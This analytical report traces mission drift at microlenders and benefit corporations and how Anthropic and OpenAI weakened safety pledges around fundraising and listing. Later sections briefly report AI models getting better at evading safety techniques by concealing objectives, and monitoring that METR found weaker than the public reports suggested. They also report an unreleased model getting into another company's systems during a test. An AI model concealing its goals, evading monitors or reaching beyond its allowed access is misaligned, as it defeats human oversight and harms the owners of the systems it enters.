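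These are the company's own figures, and prices might have fallen further without the listing. Competition had also increased, with Mexican microlenders growing from about one million customers to more than 3.8 million over the same period. The lower rate may also depend on how it is measured. J-PAL, a research network that runs experiments on poverty programmes, describes a trial in which Compartamos cut rates in 80 regions from an average of about 100% a year. Even so, there is no evidence in this record that going public made Compartamos abandon poor women. Critics had always objected to its prices, which it set long before the listing.

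The insider also argued that critics should judge a lender by its own stated goal. Compartamos wanted to provide financial services to as many people as possible in the least time, and by that standard it had done well. This is a fair point, because mission drift means abandoning a goal the company once held. But a company can also protect itself from the charge of drift by choosing a mission that growth automatically fulfils.

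### SKS

SKS Microfinance, once India's largest microlender, changed much more. An Associated Press investigation (2012) dates the shift to 2008, two years before the company went public. That October the investment firm Sandstone Capital bought a large stake and joined Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, on the board. The founder, Vikram Akula, stepped down as chief executive in December but stayed as chairman. New executives arrived from finance and insurance. SKS also sold more of its loans to banks, which took on most of the risk that borrowers would not repay.

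SKS then ran a sales drive called "Incentives Galore" from December 2009 to February 2010. Staff who signed up large numbers of borrowers could win prizes worth ten times their monthly salary, and the company shipped 8,800 televisions, refrigerators, gold coins and other rewards. Under SKS's training rules, a loan officer should form no more than 36 new borrower groups a month, but one officer formed 273. Current and former employees told the Associated Press that the company had halved the number of days it spent training borrowers, and that they no longer had time to check whether people could afford their loans. SKS filed its prospectus a month after the drive ended.

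Business Standard reports that investors asked for 14 times the shares available in the offering, and that SKS raised more than 16 billion rupees. Within months, the state of Andhra Pradesh was in crisis. The state government compiled media reports of more than 200 suicides among poor, indebted residents in late 2010, and blamed microlenders for lending too much and collecting too harshly. On 15 October it issued an ordinance against coercive lending. The Center for Global Development's *Backgrounder on India's Microfinance Crisis* (2010) describes the ordinance but cautions that the facts were unclear.

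The extent of SKS's responsibility is disputed. According to PRI (2012), the Associated Press found that an inquiry commissioned by SKS had linked its employees to at least seven deaths, and that an industry body's inquiry had linked the company to two. SKS called the allegations "baseless", according to MicroCapital, a microfinance news service. The company said that its board had not authorised any private investigation and that it had been cleared in 14 of 15 cases, with the other still pending. There is stronger evidence for the changes to training and incentives than for the link to particular deaths. Ashish Lakhanpal, a former director, admitted there had been lapses but doubted that managers had encouraged the abuses.

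SKS was growing fast and making money when it changed, so there would have been no warning in its finances. Its poor results came afterwards, with a loss of $15.6 million in the first quarter of 2011, compared with a profit of $7.6 million a year earlier, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Big Worries for Small Finance*. A shortage of money may then have made the problems harder to fix. In spring 2011 Akula proposed spending $10 million on counsellors to protect clients from taking on too much debt, but SKS never adopted the plan. He resigned that November, with losses mounting and no new funding in sight. He later conceded that Yunus had been "right" about the difficulty of bringing private capital into a social enterprise, MicroCapital reports.

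SKS's fourth-largest owner was also a group of trusts charged with protecting borrowers. The trusts' director told the Associated Press that the company had neglected its original model in the pursuit of growth, so the trusts evidently saw the problem but did not stop it.

MFTransparency's *What Do IPOs Bring to Microfinance* argues that a private company can choose investors who share its values, while a listed one has to accept whoever buys its shares. That difference is real, but SKS and Compartamos don't fit the argument neatly. SKS changed under private investors it had let in, and Compartamos kept its rates high under owners with a social mission. Preparing for a listing may be as dangerous to a company's mission as the listing itself, because managers want impressive growth figures for the prospectus. An analysis that begins on the first day of trading would miss that period.

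### What the law requires of a benefit corporation

Supporters of hybrid companies have tried to prevent drift by writing the mission into company law. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, created the public benefit corporation in 2013. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter.

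The law does not give these interests any particular weight. Directors meet their duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and one that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. This standard protects most directors who put profit first, as well as those who put the mission first. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty if they had refused Elon Musk's high offer in 2022 because they distrusted him. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, its directors might have had to consider more than the price.

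Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so people harmed by the company cannot sue unless they buy shares. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. That threshold is low for a large listed company, but most big investors have little reason to sue a board for putting profit ahead of other interests.

Delaware also requires public benefit corporations to report to their shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years. The report must state the company's objectives, the standards it uses and how well it has done. The company does not have to publish the report, and it can choose its own standards unless its charter or bylaws say otherwise. Many other states require a public report every year that uses an independent standard. But *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), by the law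 professor J. Haskell Murray, found that fewer than one in ten of the companies in his sample had complied.

*The Future or Fancy?* (2021), by Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon, found that conventional venture capital firms invested in benefit corporations between 2013 and 2019, mostly at an early stage. Investors may believe that a mission helps a business attract customers and staff. They may also have concluded that the law will rarely cost them anything. The mission is likely to last longer if investors hold the first belief than if they hold only the second.

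B Corp certification is a separate, private scheme run by B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses a company's treatment of workers, customers, communities and the environment. Companies must renew the certification periodically. A public benefit corporation does not need it, and a certified B Corp may have a different legal form where the law offers no suitable one. Certification involves more outside checking than Delaware law requires, but a company can let it lapse.

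### Etsy, Danone and Veeva

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, became a certified B Corp in 2012 and went public in April 2015. Two years later its shares traded well below their offer price. The hedge fund black-and-white Capital bought a stake and pressed Etsy to spend less. In May 2017 Etsy reported a small quarterly loss, replaced its chief executive, Chad Dickerson, and announced job cuts, followed by more in June.

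That November Etsy said it would let its certification lapse. B Lab's rules required it to become a public benefit corporation, which at the time required the approval of two thirds of shareholders, and the new management did not want the complication. Etsy gave up its certification because it declined to turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty when investors were already unhappy, not because of bad conduct. It continued some of the work, and in 2019 began paying to offset the carbon emissions from all its deliveries.

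The French food company Danone had gone further by changing its legal status. In June 2020 its shareholders voted almost unanimously to make it an *entreprise à mission*, which under French law is a company with social and environmental goals in its articles. Nine months later the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive who had championed the change. Danone's sales had fallen during the pandemic, and its shares had done worse than those of Nestlé and Unilever. Two investment firms, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, had campaigned for new leadership.

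It is unclear how much Danone's mission contributed to this. The investors complained about weak results and about one man holding both top jobs, and a conventional company with the same record might have faced the same campaign. Danone kept its legal status after Faber left, so the text of its commitment would still be at grade 0 on the severity scale for AI commitments, and an assessor would have to look for changes in conduct under his successor. The shareholders' vote for the mission was a poor guide to how patient they would be, because they voted before the mission was associated with disappointing results.

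Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, moved in the opposite direction. It listed in 2013 as a conventional corporation and became a public benefit corporation in 2021, the Associated Press reports. It was growing and profitable at the time, and its shareholders overwhelmingly approved the change. In late 2026 it was still a public benefit corporation, as were other listed companies such as the glasses retailer Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade.

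Shareholders of a listed company will sometimes accept a broader duty, as Veeva's did. But Veeva's stated purpose is to make the industries it serves more productive and to create good jobs, which is close to what a successful software company does anyway. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor who spoke to the Associated Press about Anthropic, said the real test comes if the public benefit becomes costly. Veeva has not obviously faced that test, so its record is weak evidence about whether a company would keep a promise to withhold a profitable product.

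### What came before each change

| Company | Short of cash? | Pressure from investors? | Poor results? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compartamos | In 1995, but not in the years before its listing | No clear sign | Not before its listing | Kept crisis-level interest rates for more than a decade |
| SKS | No sign of it | Probably, from 2008 | No, they came later | Less training, more aggressive sales |
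| Etsy | No sign of it | Yes | Yes | Gave up certification |
| Danone | No sign of it | Yes | Yes, compared with rivals | Removed the mission's main champion |
| Veeva | No | No | No | Took on a broader legal duty |

Investor pressure is the most common warning sign in these cases. Only Compartamos was short of cash, and that was long before its listing. If AI labs behave similarly, new directors, activist shareholders and growth targets before a listing deserve as much attention as runway. Share price alone would have been an unreliable warning sign, because SKS changed when business was good and it wanted to sell shares at a high price, while Etsy and Danone changed when shareholders were disappointed.

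This table can't be used to estimate probabilities, because its companies are famous either for something dramatic that happened to them or for being the first to try something. Hybrids that run out of money often close or sell themselves to a larger company, and few people write about their mission drift, so the table probably understates the danger of a cash shortage. It also leaves out companies that went public, kept their promises and attracted no attention.

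Mersland and Strøm's sample is a better guide to how common mission drift is than Compartamos and SKS, because its lenders were not selected for having had a scandal. Most of them sought a rating to attract outside funding, so one would expect them to be under pressure from investors, yet their loans did not grow on average. However, the study covers loan size much better than prices or the treatment of borrowers, which were the main complaints against Compartamos and SKS.

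## Anthropic's record from 2023 to its listing

Anthropic adopted its pause pledge in September 2023 and dropped it in February 2026. It published each version of its policy, and several employees publicly defended the changes, so outsiders can follow this weakening more closely than most others at AI labs. Investors put $30 billion into the company in the month it dropped the pledge, which makes the case a useful test of the idea that labs abandon promises when they run short of money.

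### How the pledge gained exceptions

Anthropic calls its frontier safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version sorted safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined. If its models improved faster than it could build the matching safeguards, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", as Mowshowitz records in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

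The pledge had an exception from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a "clearly bad actor" building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI would help with the defence.

The second version, from October 2024, replaced this with a much broader competitor clause. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The other developer no longer had to be malicious, and Anthropic would judge whether its safeguards were equivalent. If Anthropic did lower its own, it promised to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

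The pledge began at about grade 2 on the severity scale for AI commitments, because outsiders could probably tell whether an emergency that extreme existed. The competitor clause moved it to grade 3. An assessor comparing weakenings with company finances should date this one to October 2024, well before the change that made headlines.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a different promise. Under version 2.2, the ASL-3 security standard no longer required the company to be able to stop theft by employees who already had access to the systems that process model weights. Karnofsky has said that staff disagreed about whether the standard had ever covered sophisticated insiders, and that stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available. He may be right, but Anthropic chose the cheaper interpretation days before it first activated the ASL-3 safeguards.

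### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026. The new version split the old policy into measures the company would take whatever its rivals did and measures it recommended for the whole industry.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if safeguards are not ready, subject to the competitor clause | Pledge removed |
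| Protecting model weights from state-level attackers | Required at higher capability levels | Industry-wide recommendation |
| ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Models that can automate AI research | Written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Higher threshold; a written argument is an industry-wide recommendation |
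| Reports on overall risk | No regular series | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Plans for future safeguards | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of specific, non-binding goals |

Williams and Freund point out that the default had also reversed. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals were careless, but it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. An assessor who counts this conditional promise as what remains of the pause pledge would leave the grade at 3, while one who counts only the pledge itself would move it from 3 to 4. Either way, the company gave up less on paper in February 2026 than the headlines suggested, because it had already given up so much in the second version.

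Anthropic also changed its rule on automated research. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to write a safety case once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic would no longer have to write the case for a model that was well past the first threshold but short of the second.

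The new Risk Reports cover every public model and any internal model that Anthropic thinks poses significantly greater risks. They describe the danger, the safeguards and the company's reasons for going ahead. If those reasons depend partly on how little risk Anthropic adds to what other developers already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic must obtain an independent review only if a model is extremely capable and the company judges that it has significantly redacted the report.

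The roadmap includes projects to find unconventional ways to secure model weights. It also includes a plan to keep central records of all critical AI development, which AI would search for signs of misconduct. Anthropic will grade its own progress. The company also promised to try hard to match any rival with more effective safeguards, if it can do so at a similar cost.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that dangerous capabilities had been much harder to identify than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

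Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act together, but the tests were too ambiguous to do so, and federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic had been able to introduce the ASL-3 safeguards at what it called reasonable cost, but it doubted that it could build the next level alone. It cited a report in which the research institute RAND described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

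Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described the consequences of keeping the pledge in more detail. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that a model would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to secure the weights against state attackers by then without a pause that might last years, or deployment restrictions with much the same effect. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, so he felt pressure to conclude that none had.

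In any case, he did not think a pause would make the world safer, because some companies close behind would treat it as an opportunity. Kaplan similarly told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Karnofsky said his main motive was to correct design flaws, and that he had been pushing for the change for about a year.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

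Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic should not have paused merely because it had once said it would, and he credits the company for admitting the change before it had to act on it. He objects that people had relied on the promise. In an earlier online exchange, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

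Hubinger replied that he had only said where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. His colleague Drake Thomas conceded that many employees, including himself, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this was poor judgement, but he thought the new policy was better.

These exchanges affect how an assessor should grade the change. The pledge had been weak since 2024 if judged by its text alone, but employees had described it to outsiders as close to an absolute promise. Judged by their descriptions, removing it was a move from 0 to 4. It makes sense to record both readings, as with xAI's honesty threshold, because employees' assurances also influence what recruits, policymakers and other companies do.

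Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that Anthropic had already benefited from the stronger reading. He said the pledge had helped it recruit people who worried about AI, answer critics, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment but disputed the claim about regulation, saying that the aim had been to show lawmakers that such rules could work. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, a company gets most of the benefits of a pause pledge before it has to pause, so it has less and less reason to keep the pledge.

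Some commenters on Karnofsky's explanation raised his financial interest in Anthropic, since he is married to Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder. Others objected to his treating political will as outside the company's control. They argued that if competition was forcing Anthropic to drop a rule that protected people, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, should have been saying so loudly and calling for a coordinated pause.

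Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought admitting a constraint was better than keeping a promise the company would not honour. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and later invoked the competitor clause, it would have had a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They also valued the Risk Reports, because no other frontier lab explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

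They worried mainly that Anthropic would still be assessing its own work and that other companies would weaken their commitments too, without publishing similar reports. Two months later, Meta removed its own instruction to stop development, though it also promised public reports. Meta may already have been planning the change, so the timing is only weak evidence that Anthropic's example influenced it.

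Chris Painter of METR also feared that, without the old policy's thresholds, danger might rise so gradually that no single moment would cause alarm. Under that policy, a single test result could have halted development and alerted everyone.

### A rich company with close rivals

A shortage of cash cannot explain the timing. According to the newsletter article *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic raised its $30 billion that February at a valuation of $380 billion. Mowshowitz reports October figures which imply that the company had used up only about $10 billion since its founding, a third of what it raised in the February round.

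The changes also don't look like an attempt to save money. A company trying to do that would probably cut research, testing and security, but Version 3.0 kept the existing safeguards and added a good deal of work on reports.

Investors could still have wanted Anthropic to drop the pledge, since it might one day have stopped the company from selling its best model. But Thomas said staff could read early discussion of a similar policy in January 2025, 13 months before the funding round, so the round cannot have started the process. It could have influenced the final decision, because the board approved the text only shortly before publication, though there is no public evidence that any investor asked for the change.

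The same dates limit how much one can attribute to the stock market listing. Fortune's *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (2026) appeared on 1 June, just over three months after version 3.0. A company preparing to sell shares has a reason to remove a clause that could halt its main business, and SKS also changed its practices before its own listing. But Anthropic was discussing the idea long before.

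Rivalry explains the change better. Kaplan and Karnofsky both gave it as a reason, and the new policy reflects it by promising stronger safeguards when rivals adopt them or when Anthropic is clearly ahead. The potential losses from a pause were also growing quickly. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was arguably in the lead by then, so it had a lot to lose by stopping.

Learning also explains part of the change. Anthropic had found real defects in its thresholds and began redesigning them before they forced a pause. The safeguards it still required were ones it had already built, while the more demanding ones became recommendations. That choice is consistent both with avoiding expense and with having learned which safeguards were feasible.

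Anthropic's omissions are more informative. Williams and Freund suggested that it could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its roadmap, or required the board to approve any release above a certain level of capability. Either promise would have been feasible and fairly inexpensive, and neither depended on what rivals did. A company that was only correcting unworkable rules would have had little reason to omit them. Anthropic therefore probably rewrote the policy because of what it had learned, but left itself so much freedom because delays are costly.

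### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the same month, Anthropic gave up federal business to keep its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War had wanted to use its models for any lawful purpose, and designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after Anthropic refused.

Anthropic sued, and Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with the company in August 2026, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ended, and that customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

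Anthropic kept these limits through its listing, so they remain at grade 0. Rivals could accept the work Anthropic refused, so competition alone does not determine which promises the company gives up.

Still, a long pause would have cost Anthropic far more than refusing certain uses. The refusal lost it one group of customers and risked losing others, but it could still train its models and sell them to everyone else. A pause would have threatened the whole business. The usage limits were also easier to apply, because Anthropic could tell what the government was asking for without an ambiguous test.

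The moral responsibility may also have felt different. Anthropic justified dropping the pause pledge by arguing that other companies would build dangerous models anyway. The same argument could be made about autonomous weapons, but a company that supplies the model for a weapon is more directly involved than one that only keeps pace with its rivals. The dispute left Mowshowitz with more hope for a stand that a lab takes now than for one it promises to take later.

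This comparison suggests that forecasters should treat a commitment that already costs a company money differently from one that would only do so later. Keeping the first kind shows at least some willingness to lose money for it, but a pause pledge can remain in a policy for years without anyone learning whether the company would honour it.

### Whether Anthropic keeps the replacement promises

Outsiders can check the Risk Reports much sooner. In October 2026 METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The review examined Anthropic's argument and evidence for its claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low.

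METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. It based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on the company's safeguards or training methods. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the published report would therefore have overestimated Anthropic's ability to catch misbehaviour.

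Anthropic is keeping its promise to report on risk, and it gave a capable critic enough access to find serious faults. In February it had said that none of its models yet required outside review, so this was more scrutiny than the policy then required. But Karnofsky acknowledged that nothing in version 3.0 forces a report to be good, and he expected outside comparison and embarrassment to push the company to write good ones.

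METR's review is an early example of that pressure, and the next few reports will show whether it works. If Anthropic strengthens its monitoring and evidence, the reports will do part of what the company wanted the old thresholds to do. If it instead publishes similar reports about much more capable models, it will technically keep its promise, but the main reason for METR's reassurance will no longer apply.

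### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's public statements about slowing down have followed the logic of version 3.0. Days after its confidential filing in June, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and the agreement could be enforced, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Mowshowitz found that in the October prospectus, Anthropic offered to host embedded evaluators unilaterally but made the rest of its plan for pacing AI development conditional on the whole industry taking part. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to improve AI.

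Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Nolan reports that it told investors its ability to measure whether its models were aligned might decline as a result. METR had raised a similar concern about the company's methods days earlier.

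Anthropic said less about the costs it would accept to reduce these risks. It told investors that safety assessments could lead it to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use, and that it would decide case by case. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) notes that under the current policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance, make the final decision. Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety.

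A prospectus is an imperfect guide to a company's intentions because lawyers write the risk section partly to protect the company from lawsuits, which encourages long lists of hazards and few promises. Anthropic told investors that it might withhold a model, which also makes it harder for them to complain later that a delay surprised them. This gives future safety decisions a small but useful protection, though the wording doesn't oblige the company to do anything.

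The filing also describes the company's concern about safety as a business risk. Anthropic warned that its positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It also warned that people might use its own statements about AI risk against it in court (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). This legal risk could weaken the Risk Reports in particular, because a listed company's lawyers have a reason to soften any passage admitting that a model is dangerous.

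Anthropic may also have fewer supporters who will hold it to its promises. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by late November the company was losing allies in the AI safety movement that had helped create it. If its remaining supporters care less about its old promises, the company will suffer less for breaking its new ones.

Sharma proposes that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. Anthropic's third-quarter figures are enough for a rough estimate. If the company's sales stopped growing for three months, revenue would fall below its previous path by about $0.6 billion in the first month, $1.2 billion in the second and $1.8 billion in the third, or $3.6 billion in all. If only half of its growth depended on the new model, the shortfall would be $1.8 billion. A 90-day delay could therefore wipe out most or all of a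 quarter's adjusted operating profit, though Anthropic could easily cover it from its reserves.

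## OpenAI's record from nonprofit to planned listing

Anthropic was rich when it dropped its pause pledge. OpenAI, by contrast, has twice openly cited a need for money as its reason for changing, but both changes were to who owned the company and what investors could earn. Its safety promises weakened at other times, when rivals were close or chips were scarce. In 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, OpenAI slowed its research and gave up a model it had planned to release.

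### The nonprofit and its charter

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders said it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They announced $1 billion in pledges, but donors eventually gave only about $130 million. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, one of the founders, contributed about $38 million of that.

OpenAI's founding statement described a purpose but created no duty that OpenAI could break. OpenAI made its first specific promise in its 2018 charter. It feared that developers racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, would have no time for safety. It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another safety-conscious project with compatible values if that project came close to building AGI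 first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

Like a pause pledge, this promise would cost OpenAI money only once it applied, and OpenAI has never announced that a rival project qualified. OpenAI decides which projects qualify and left the details to later agreements, so the promise started at grade 3 on the severity scale.

### The capped-profit company

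In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they invested, and anything above that cap would go to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive $1 billion before the cap applied.

OpenAI said it needed billions of dollars for computing and wanted to offer shares to its staff. Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later. Sam Altman, the chief executive, testified in court in 2026 that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026).

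How long OpenAI's cash would last would have been a poor predictor of its decision to take on investors. A nonprofit with modest spending can last a long time on donations, but OpenAI wanted to build systems that its donors would never pay for. Taking on investors didn't alter any safety rule, but it meant that OpenAI had backers who would lose money if it held a product back.

### The promise of computing power

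In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to safety research. Because the promise didn't cover computing power secured later, the promised amount became a smaller share of the company's total each year. If that total tripled annually, the share would be less than 1% by 2026.

OpenAI does not appear to have kept the promise even so. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the "Superalignment" team that was to use the chips, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his researchers had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, reported at the time that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and had never given it anything close to 20%. OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute this.

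OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team in late 2024. Rosie Campbell, who left the company as a result, testified in 2026 that OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without that kind of work, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. She also worried that new board members had less safety experience than the people they replaced. Under cross-examination, she acknowledged that OpenAI needed computing power for its commercial products.

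OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 but could still raise money, and took in $6.6 billion that October. Chips were harder to get than money, as they later were for Anthropic, and OpenAI also needed them to serve ChatGPT's users.

If the reports are right, the promise went from grade 0 to grade 4 by May 2024, although its text didn't change. The four-year period ends in July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still provide the computing power, but the team that was supposed to receive it no longer exists.

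### Less time for testing and a competitor clause

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had about a week to test GPT-4o before its release that May, and that the company sent invitations to the launch party before testing was finished. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months to examine a new model now had days. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

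OpenAI had never promised a minimum testing period, so these reports support a grade of 1 at most. Shorter testing can also be better than longer testing. Still, studies of other industries suggest that commercial pressure should lead to hurried work before it affects published rules, and OpenAI's record fits that order.

Days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The company kept its rules for models with High and Critical capabilities, under which an internal safety group recommends safeguards and OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject its advice, but it added a competitor clause.

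If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. Before doing so, it must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the rival. The clause applies only after a rival's release, whereas Anthropic's 2024 version applied when a rival was about to cross a threshold. But OpenAI decides which safeguards are comparable, so the change is a move from 0 to 3.

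On the same day, OpenAI also removed persuasion, such as a model's ability to change people's political views, from the severe risks that the framework tracks. It said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and instructions to models. This second weakening attracted less attention.

A cash shortage probably doesn't explain either change. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced a funding round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, at a valuation of $300 billion. OpenAI justified the clause by citing what rivals might do. Several of them had released strong models that winter, which made delay more damaging to OpenAI.

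### The end of the profit cap

The SoftBank deal put pressure on a different promise, because the round could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. Investors in the 2024 round could also ask for their money back if a restructuring took more than two years.

In October 2025 OpenAI converted its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation. The conversion gave investors ordinary shares and removed the cap on their profits. The nonprofit kept control on terms agreed with two state attorneys general. OpenAI said it needed ordinary shares to raise the far larger sums that building AGI would require.

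The conversion is the change in OpenAI's record most directly linked to money, because investors had written a deadline for it into their contracts. A forecaster who knew those terms could have predicted the conversion and roughly when it would happen. But the terms concerned the company's structure, so they are much weaker evidence about when OpenAI would change a rule on testing or release.

### What Musk's lawsuit revealed about motive

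Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in 2024, claiming they had betrayed the nonprofit's mission. He sought up to $134 billion and the removal of both men. The case revealed private notes written while the founders were deciding whether to keep the nonprofit. These notes are rare evidence of what a company's leaders thought while a promise was still in force.

In September 2017 Brockman wrote: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics". That month Shivon Zilis, an adviser to the company, told Musk that Brockman wanted to keep the nonprofit structure. In November, Brockman and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Brockman then wrote privately that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then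 it was a lie", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

These notes show that at least one founder, Brockman, was thinking about his own wealth when he considered OpenAI's structure, and that he doubted an assurance the company had just given. They don't show that wealth was his main reason. He was also trying to escape Musk's control, and the notes show that he was uneasy about misleading Musk. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had himself proposed a for-profit company, on the condition that he run it.

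Sam Brunson, a law professor whom Roytburg interviewed, doubted that the notes proved fraud, because the nonprofit still existed and nonprofits may own profitable businesses. He thought that to prove fraud, Musk would need an explicit promise that OpenAI would never create such a business.

Brockman testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). A 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost him almost $300 million. His stake may matter more for today's commitments than what he wanted in 2017, because he now helps run the company and a long delay could reduce its value.

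The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims, Fortune (2026) reports. Jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. The evidence on whether money drove the founders therefore comes from the notes and the testimony, not the verdict.

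### A dispute in February and a slowdown in August

OpenAI showed little sign of growing more cautious in early 2026. In February it released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that critics thought its framework required. According to Gallagher, OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. If the critics are right about the wording, OpenAI's interpretation moved the rule from 0 to 3, because only OpenAI would decide when the safeguards applied.

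OpenAI was under strong commercial pressure at the time. Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, had become a hit, and Axios described OpenAI's updated Codex as part of an aggressive response. OpenAI also had more than $1.4 trillion in long-term obligations. Its cash, including the $122 billion it raised early in the year, would have covered about a tenth of them.

That summer, during an internal cybersecurity test, one of OpenAI's unreleased models got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had Critical cyber capabilities. The framework's rule on safeguards during development now applied.

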